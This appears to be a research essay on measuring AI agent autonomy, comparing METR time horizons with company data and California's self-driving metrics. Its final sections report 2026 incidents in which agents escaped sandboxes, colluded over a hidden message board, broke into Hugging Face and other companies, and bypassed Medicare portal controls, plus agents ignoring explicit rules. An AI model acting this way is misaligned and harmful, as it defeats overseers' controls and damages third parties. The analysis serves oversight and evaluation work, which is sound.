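Naam raised OpenAI's figure because some requests may have been ambiguous or impossible, and because the agents' tools sometimes failed. If one task in ten is impossible, for example, an agent that completes 80% of the possible tasks completes only 72% of all tasks. On the October curve implied by OpenAI's data, agents reach 72% on tasks of about 32 minutes and 80% on tasks of 16 minutes, so the impossible tasks would halve the apparent 80% horizon. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted. A similar correction for Google would narrow the 41-fold gap, but a factor of two would still leave it at about 20-fold.

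The benchmark figures are also uncertain because Naam didn't use METR measurements of the same models. He estimated their 80% time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. If the index overstates a model by five points, the estimated gap is twice as large as it should be. The highest measured 80% horizon he cites is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that value instead would reduce the gaps to about 27 times for Google and 15 times for OpenAI. But Mythos Preview is an older model from a different company, so these smaller ratios aren't necessarily more accurate.

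Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict if extrapolated. He concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about both current capabilities and future growth. His evidence shows that a benchmark horizon doesn't transfer directly to work inside an AI company. It is weaker evidence that the agents lack the ability the benchmark measures, because several other things could produce the gap.

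### What could explain the gap

One possible explanation is that the two sides base their task times on different people. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and people who already know it can be around ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a job listed as 16 minutes might take a newcomer almost three hours. A tenfold difference in speed would reduce Naam's gaps to about 3 for OpenAI and 4 for Google. But if the estimates already assume a newcomer, this explains none of the gap. The difference in speed also can't explain why the gap is growing unless it increases with the length of the task, as Witkin suspects.

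Staff may also give agents unusually hard or vague jobs. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours had increased nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. People are therefore delegating longer tasks, but Naam's comparison already accounts for length, so the tasks would explain the gap only if they were harder than test tasks of the same length. That could happen if a researcher hands over a bug only after failing to fix it, or does the easy 15-minute jobs herself because describing them would take just as long. But researchers also learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that work, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

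The way OpenAI counts interventions could also widen the gap. In METR's test nobody steps in, so an agent that makes a mistake has a chance to recover. A researcher who sees the same mistake may correct it at once, and the task then does not count as completed without help. Some of these agents would have succeeded if the researcher had waited.

Real tasks often lack the automatic checks that give agents a clear target in METR's tasks, and a researcher may not know exactly what she wants until she sees a first attempt. Lee adds that people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. TechRadar reports that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. OpenAI's success rates could therefore be too high if the classifier accepts such work, or too low if it rejects work that the researcher was happy with.

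Finally, the benchmark may overstate what models can do in general. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) has driven progress in coding and maths, where software can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Most of METR's original tasks can be checked by software, so models may have improved faster on them than on the rest of a researcher's work. This would explain a growing gap, which a constant difference in human speed would not.

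These causes can combine, and none of them has to be extreme. If insiders are eight times faster, the benchmark-based estimate is twice too high and vague instructions halve the horizon, the total gap is 32-fold. Companies could separate the causes with data that they are well placed to collect:

| Possible cause | What to collect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders work faster | Times for the same company tasks from insiders and newcomers | Using newcomers' times removes most of the gap |
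| Staff delegate harder jobs | Agents' results on a random sample of all jobs, including those staff kept | Agents do better on the random sample than on delegated jobs |
| Researchers step in early | Results when staff leave a random half of low-risk jobs alone | Many of the agents recover from their mistakes |
| Real tasks lack clear checks | Results on the same jobs with and without a precise specification and tests | Success rises sharply when agents have both |
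| The benchmark overstates ability | Results on company tasks and METR tasks with similar human times, instructions and checks | Agents still do better on METR's tasks |

A company should also keep a fixed set of real jobs and run each new model on them. If success on these jobs rises as quickly as success on everyday requests, better agents probably explain both increases. If only success on everyday requests rises, staff have probably changed what they delegate.

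### Tasks that need judgement

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR tested the part of AI research that is hardest to score automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement because a design can be clear, detailed and technically correct but measure something nobody needs to know. The strength of the result depends on how many designs the researchers rated. If they rated 10, a system with a true success rate as high as 26% would still produce no useful designs about one time in twenty. If they rated 50, that rate would drop to about 6%. The result would also be more informative if raters had scored human designs alongside the system's, without knowing which were which. If METR's researchers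 rejected most human designs too, the result would show only that useful evaluations are rare.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days to write their own papers. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

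The research team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. AI reviews of their drafts identified many of the problems the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also stopped with hours left and over half their budget for model use unspent.

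Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The agents were also older than those in METR's update. But some of the failures don't depend on the reviewers' taste. The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to request reviews and how long the paper could be. If a company left such an agent alone for six days, the finished paper might not show that the agent had dropped a better idea on the first day.

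### What a release team can infer

A release team can use a test score to compare models on work that resembles the test, such as self-contained software tasks with a clear result. The team should not treat the time horizon as the length of job it can leave an agent to do alone. Dividing the horizon by 33 would not fix this, because that ratio comes from one company's research work, rests on several uncertain estimates and seems to be changing.

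A large gap in time horizons can correspond to a smaller gap in failure rates. Suppose a model has an 80% time horizon of four hours, and a team wants to let it do 30-minute jobs without supervision. With natural logarithms and a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, METR's curve gives odds of success of 4 × 8^0.6, or about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. The October curve from OpenAI's data predicts about 73%. The four-hour horizon is 15 times as long as the 16-minute horizon from OpenAI's data, but the predicted failure rates differ only about fourfold, at 7 and 27 jobs in 100. The failure rate is more useful to a team deciding how much checking the work needs.

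The best evidence would come from the team's own work. It could draw 100 recent jobs at random, run the agent on copies of them without help, and have people who know the work review the results. If the agent succeeds on 80, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 71% to 87%. The team should repeat this for each important kind of work, because an average would hide differences like those OpenAI found. It should also consider how often the agent will do the job. If failures are independent, an agent with a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs has about a 9% chance of handling ten runs correctly.

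Agents that rarely succeed unassisted can still be useful under supervision. When OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that researchers get a lot from agents that still need help.

Poor results in everyday work also shouldn't reassure a team worried about misuse. An attacker can pick a target, check whether the break-in worked and try again if it didn't, so he doesn't need an agent that can handle vague requests from colleagues or choose a promising research question. A controlled test of hacking tasks is probably more relevant to misuse risk than a company's records of ordinary work, and a developer would be mistaken to lower its estimate of the danger because of Naam's comparison.

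## What self-driving cars show about autonomy metrics

The evidence on AI agents at work covers less than a year at a few companies, but self-driving cars have a much longer record. For about a decade, California required companies testing them on public roads to report disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the software. Dividing the count by the miles driven gave a simple autonomy metric, which the state dropped in April 2026.

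### A count of takeovers

Each company with a test permit filed a yearly report of its miles in autonomous mode, its disengagements and the reasons for them. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required the driver to take control. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the reports to argue that the cars still needed a person at the wheel.

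Comparing one company with another was harder. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* gives several reasons. Some companies relied more on simulation and others on road tests. Engineers sometimes disengaged on purpose to check a system. A company could do its testing in other states, none of which required these reports. The definition of a disengagement was also loose enough that one company could report an event that another omitted.

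The choice of route alone could reverse a ranking. Suppose two companies use identical cars that need a takeover once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in cities. Each company drives 100,000 miles. If the first drives 90% of them on motorways, it reports 29 disengagements (9 + 20). If the second drives 90% of them in cities, it reports 181 (1 + 180), and its cars look six times worse. If the second company then replays each takeover in simulation and reports only those in which the car would have hit something, say one in ten, its count falls to about 18 and its cars look better than the first company's.

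The industry also objected. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons* for the California Department of Motor Vehicles' new rules, companies were "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety. They also complained that they would have to report routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The objection is sound, even though the companies had an obvious interest in not publishing an embarrassing number. A company that is careful and tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report a worse figure.

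The DMV came to share this view. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), it still asked for disengagement counts in applications for driverless permits. A year later it removed them because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the legal definition. Because the DMV itself described the rule in two ways, companies probably counted disengagements differently too.

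### What California collects now

The new rules, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, replace the single count with several reports:

| Report | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Crashes | Every crash covered by the federal reporting order |
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
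| Hard braking | Each loss of at least 3 m/s of speed with braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more |
| Miles | All miles in autonomous mode, with and without a test driver |

Except for crash reporting, these duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, so there is little data yet. Hard braking has the clearest definition, because a company can read it directly from the car's instruments. It is also plausibly linked to harm. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But a car that brakes hard to avoid a child has done the right thing, so a high count is a reason to review the events before judging the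 car.

Reports of system failures still depend on the company's judgement about why a driver took over. But the DMV has closed one loophole by requiring companies to report every failure, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened next.

The immobilisation reports cover a problem that takeovers in test cars could not show. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and cars from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped in the road. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such events only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly's briefing.

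### Levels of driving automation

California's rules also use an autonomy scale. The engineering body SAE International publishes it as standard J3016, and it was a model for the levels that Feng and colleagues propose for AI agents. It sorts driving features by what the person and the system each do:

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over if something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person |
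| 1 | The person, while the system controls either steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | The system controls both, while the person watches the road | The person |
| 3 (conditional) | The system, in certain conditions | The person, when the system asks |
| 4 (high) | The system, in certain conditions | The system |
| 5 (full) | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

The scale is useful in law because it settles who has which duty. California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply from Level 3 upwards, where the person no longer has to watch the road. A company can't avoid the rules by choosing a different label, because the DMV may judge the level from demonstrations, other agencies' reports or media coverage.

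A higher level means the system has a larger role in driving, though people easily read the levels as a safety ranking. California counts a car as autonomous if its maker designed it "with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5, so a prototype that drives badly can still qualify. A shuttle that drives slowly around a campus and a taxi that drives in heavy traffic can both be Level 4, but their risks are very different. The level also doesn't show how often a car needs remote help. Under California's definitions, a remote assistant can advise a stuck car while the car continues to do the driving. A car that needs this advice every mile and one that needs it once a month would both be Level 4.

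### Crash rates

Crashes are closer to what the public cares about. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It amended the order in June 2025. California has adopted the amended version and will keep applying it even if the federal government withdraws the order. An amendment can change a company's reported crash total even if its driving stays the same, so anyone comparing crashes before and after June 2025 should apply one definition of a reportable crash to both periods.

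By June 2026, companies had reported 927 crashes in the previous 12 months, and 218 injury crashes and two deaths since 2021. These totals can't show whether the cars are safe, because the data reported under the order don't include miles driven. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Tesla accounts for most reports about Level 2 systems, but attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore include every company that files reports, but it can't measure how often any company's cars crash.

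Comparing crash rates requires a common standard for counting crashes and a record of miles driven. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, describes a study that began with 736 crashes on public roads. Self-driving companies report minor scrapes that most people would never report to the police, so the researchers applied one standard to every crash and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. Comparing all 736 with human crashes in police records would have overstated the cars' comparable crashes more than fourfold. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

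Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that this was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places and years. Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin, a difference that a single national figure would have hidden.

Waymo's own researchers had already published peer-reviewed comparisons. Over 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks. They later extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes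 another study, which used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general. Newer cars might explain part of that, so the study also compared Waymo with recent models that had modern driver assistance, and the reduction was still 90%.

The newest figures come from Waymo and cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, which implies about 3 for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. With so few events, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. The 82% figure is more certain because it is based on about 185 crashes.

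These results apply to the roads where Waymo drives, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. On those roads, Waymo's record is far better evidence than a disengagement rate, because the miles driven are known, crashes are defined the same way for Waymo's cars and human drivers, and the human baseline comes from similar roads. Findings from company researchers, insurance claims and an independent institute agree, so one favourable choice of method is unlikely to have produced the result.

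### How much driving a rare event needs

Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries, because people drive a very long way between them. If the chance of a death on any mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

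upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this to the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance.

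Waymo's total is only now approaching 275 million miles, and a single death would break the condition that those miles be free of deaths. If both of the deaths reported to NHTSA had happened in Waymo's miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 6.3 per 275 million miles, or 2.3 per 100 million, twice the human rate. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than that, and the record on injuries suggests they are, but the count of deaths can't yet show it.

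Measuring the rate of more common events takes far less driving. People have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would show a rate no higher than theirs. California requires 50,000 miles with a test driver before it will consider an ordinary car for driverless testing. Driving that far without a crash would only show a rate below 6,000 per 100 million miles, which is more than 30 times the human rate. The DMV says it does not rely on this minimum alone. It also asks the company for a safety case, which it needs because 50,000 miles is very weak evidence of safety.

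### Where AI agents differ

The arithmetic works equally well for AI agents, with sessions or agent-hours in place of miles, but its assumptions don't carry over as easily. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a mailing-list discussion, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that the RAND calculation assumes the system and its pattern of use stay the same. Waymo doesn't fully meet this assumption either, because it updates its software, but its cars still do one job on similar streets. An AI agent may get a new model every few months and a new harness in between, and users can give it a different job every hour.

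Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month and wants to show that its agent deletes live data in fewer than one session in 100,000. It would need 300,000 sessions without a deletion, which would take two and a half years, and by then it would be using a different agent. A developer that sees 10 million sessions a month would reach 300,000 in a day. But if only 1% of those sessions had access to live data, the developer would need three months of records, and the result might still not apply to a customer who grants broader permissions.

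Sessions also vary more than miles do. Reading a document and changing a payment system each count as one session, though only the second can do much damage. There is no human baseline either. Police and insurers record how often people crash, but nobody seems to keep a comparable record of how many times engineers delete the wrong database per thousand hours of work. A developer could still compare two versions of its own agent on the same kinds of task, which would show whether the new version was safer than the old one but not whether either was as safe as a person.

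The bound also assumes that failures are independent. That assumption can fail even for cars, as it did when a power cut in San Francisco stopped many of them at once after millions of uneventful miles. Copies of an AI model also share weaknesses. If a certain kind of instruction hidden in a web page can take over an agent, a million sessions without such a page provide almost no evidence about what will happen when thousands of copies read one on the same day.

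## Whether autonomy scores predict incidents

Anyone can compare a metric for self-driving cars with the cars' crash records. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a set of break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. These were incidents, meaning events in which an AI system went outside its authorised bounds and caused harm or gained access it should not have had. There are too few to test statistically whether autonomy scores predict incidents, but the details show what a score would have to measure.

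### Three cases from 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran them as agents in sandboxes without internet access, and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure their full ability. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages, and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

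Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They seem to have wanted clues about how the test's scoring program worked more than the answers.

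The breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found that Claude had broken into real systems in six of them. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

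In the Medicare case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in June when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

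| | Hugging Face | Three organisations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Tested autonomy | No public figure for the main model | None given in Anthropic's disclosure | Unknown |
| Permissions | Run code and install packages, without internet access | Attack a fictional target, with no limit on where to look | Research a question online |
| Unasked action | Left the sandbox and broke into an outside company | Attacked real organisations | Bypassed a block and read non-public files |
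| Failed safeguard | Network isolation, and the response to earlier alerts | Checks on internet access, and monitoring of test runs | The portal's access controls, and monitoring on both sides |
| Warning from a published autonomy figure | No | No | No |

The last row needs some defence, because published time horizons, such as METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, did show that leading models could complete long software tasks. A developer could have taken these scores as a warning to strengthen its sandboxes in general, but could not have used them to identify which model or test to worry about. The same warning would have applied to the 141,000 runs in Anthropic's review that ended without a break-in.

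The break-ins also happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were running cybersecurity tests to find out what their models could do, before the results could be compared with any threshold. Safeguards installed just before release would have come too late in all three cases.

### Ability, propensity and opportunity

An agent can break into a system only if it has an opportunity, tries to use it and is able to succeed. The expected number of incidents is therefore

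runs × P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given an opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose a developer has a million runs, and 1% of them give the agent an opportunity to break into a system. If the agent attempts it in 2% of those runs and succeeds in half of its attempts, the developer should expect 100 incidents. If a better model succeeds in 60% of its attempts, the number rises to 120. If a change to the harness instead cuts the attempt rate from 2% to 0.02%, the number falls to one. A time horizon mainly helps estimate the success rate, and only to the extent that breaking into systems resembles METR's tasks.

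Two of the three cases required little ability, and a weaker model might have managed either. In one, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The other was the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Hugging Face attack required more ability, because the agents had to discover several unknown vulnerabilities and combine them.

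The best evidence that propensity matters separately is an experiment OpenAI ran after the breach, which measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task during the same cybersecurity test. With Codex's prompt and harness, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the lighter prompts OpenAI uses in research. The underlying model was the same, so a time horizon reported under its name would not have changed. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but a reduction of that size would be hard to explain by chance. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, also argued in response to the attack that an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change.

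Opportunity also depends on the task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for a way out.

People who favour time horizons can reasonably reply that these terms aren't independent. A more able agent can create its own opportunity, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke out of a closed sandbox. Agents that can work for longer also meet more obstacles and have more time to get around them. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer. This makes it plausible that incidents rise with the time horizon, but developers set how much reasoning they allow, and two models with the same horizon can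 run with very different limits.

In deliberate misuse, the attacker intends the harm and looks for opportunities to cause it, so a time horizon could predict misuse fairly well but accidents like these poorly.

A measure of granted autonomy would not have done much better. Inspectors who read the settings, as Cihon and colleagues did with open-source agents, would have recorded that the agents in OpenAI's test had no internet access. That would have matched the settings, but the agents could break through the barrier. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt gave incorrect information about the internet connection. To find out what an agent can reach, an assessor has to test the barriers as well as read the configuration.

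### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

There were warning signs before the breach, but none came from a score. On 8 May an agent that could not reach the files it needed tried to get to the internet by breaking through the package service. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of the package service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or did not act on.

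OpenAI also had data from which it could have calculated a propensity score. When it later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a similar rise in serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents. Tracking these rates during training would have given a developer a much more specific warning than a time horizon would.

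But by then OpenAI had tuned its monitoring to find the behaviour it had seen in the breach. The value of the signal also depends on how often it gives a false alarm. If the same rates rise in nine other training runs that lead to no incident, a developer that stopped every such run would stop ten to prevent one breach. That might be worthwhile, but OpenAI has not published the comparison with other runs that would show whether it is.

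The breach surprised even one of its investigators, who had better access to the evidence than most people. In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot. One person's surprise is weak evidence about a metric, but it suggests that the published figures had not led specialists to expect such a breach.

### What propensity tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to measure propensity directly. In one set of tests, it recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14%. A developer could use this result to rule out a rate of 0.1%, but not to distinguish a model that takes unsanctioned actions in 6% of runs from one that does so in 12%.

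Another of the institute's tests gave a clearer comparison. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI's cybersecurity filters were off for Astra. The strength of the evidence for a difference depends on the number of runs. With 48 runs of each model, for example, the counts would be 14 and 3, and the confidence intervals would nearly overlap, at about 18–43% and 2–17%.

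These rates also mix propensity with ability, because they count only completed attacks. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but one succeeds nearly every time and the other succeeds in a fifth of its attempts. Their rates would be close to the institute's results, even though both models are equally inclined to attack. A propensity test should therefore count attempts and successes separately.

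The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary sessions. Anthropic's review found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 4 per 100,000, which is nearly 7,000 times lower. The models and tasks differ, but much of the gap is probably due to how often the models had an opportunity to misbehave. A good propensity test provides one in every run, whereas most of Anthropic's runs may never have put a real target within reach. If only 100 of those runs had involved a real company with the same name as the fictional target, four break-ins among them would be a rate of 4%.

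An agent's behaviour can also depend on what other agents are doing. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in July, the 1,200 that used the message board were 4% of the total. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. A test that ran each agent alone would have missed the influence of other agents, and a developer that multiplied the resulting rate by the number of agents would have badly underestimated the risk.

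Simulations may overstate the danger if a model breaks rules because it treats the test as a game. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then incorrectly concluded that it was in a simulation. But Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and this never made it stop. Only Anthropic's newest model stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. A regulator therefore can't apply a single correction to convert simulated rates into real-world rates.

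### What incident records leave out

Checking propensity rates or time horizons against real outcomes requires counting incidents, which the existing records make difficult. There is no obvious unit to count. Anthropic counts three incidents involving six runs, while *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers all of them. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or as 700. The Australian government first said that OpenAI agents had also visited three other official websites but had read only public information. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government websites, some of it non-public. A study that counted every visit would get a different total from one that counted only unauthorised access.

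The incident count also depends on who looks for incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, and Kwon agreed that the breach might have stayed hidden if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

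OpenAI now spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records, and has told over 100 organisations about incidents that involved them. A careful search like this makes a developer look worse. A developer that has 20 incidents and finds 90% of them reports 18, while one that has 60 and finds 10% reports 6. Anyone who relies on the reports will conclude that the less careful developer is three times safer.

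Reports can also arrive long after the event:

| | Incident | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Developer or government announced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

A comparison of autonomy scores with publicly known incidents at the end of June would have included none of these cases, although the Medicare breach and at least one of Anthropic's cases had already happened. Researchers need to wait several months after the observation period before they finalize the incident count.

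OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models. Under its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has no timetable for complex ones. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The deadlines therefore don't cover the kind of incident that matters most for validating a score.

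The framework is also limited as a source of data because it is voluntary and covers misbehaviour in general, including models that hide mistakes or make up figures without gaining access to anything. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI released six reports with the framework and warned that they "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported such cases months late, and that OpenAI says there is no industry-wide standard for disclosure.

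A legal duty to report incidents could fix part of this. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. But incident reports alone would have the same weakness as America's federal crash reports, which don't include miles driven. The law should also require companies to report the agents' permissions and their exposure, meaning the number of runs or agent-hours over which the incidents occurred. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are a rare example of a published exposure count. OpenAI has said only that its review spanned "billions" of runs.

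No published study appears to relate autonomy scores or levels to incident rates. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has mapped incidents from early 2026, but its mapping leaves out agents that caused no incidents. Suppose eight out of ten listed incidents involved agents that worked without approval. If 80% of all agents work that way, their incident rate is the same as that of other agents. If 20% do, their rate is 16 times as high. Someone who knows that an agent caused a breach may also rate its autonomy higher than they would have before the breach. Unless the coders used only information from before each incident, the mapping is better evidence of what can go wrong than of whether autonomy makes incidents more likely.

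### A study that could test the scores

In a proper validation study, researchers would record the time horizon, the level of granted autonomy and the rate of unsanctioned attempts in a standard test for each combination of model and harness before any incidents occur. They would not revise these scores later. METR's estimates for existing models changed when it expanded its task suite, and researchers who had already seen the incidents could choose whichever of the old and new figures fitted best.

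They would also need a definition of an incident that applies to every developer. An incident could be defined as an agent gaining access to, or changing, a system or data outside its written authorisation. The Medicare breach would count, but reading a public page on another government website would not. Two people who don't know the agent's scores should independently classify each case and grade its severity. Actions by agents working together should count as one incident, with the number of agents recorded separately.

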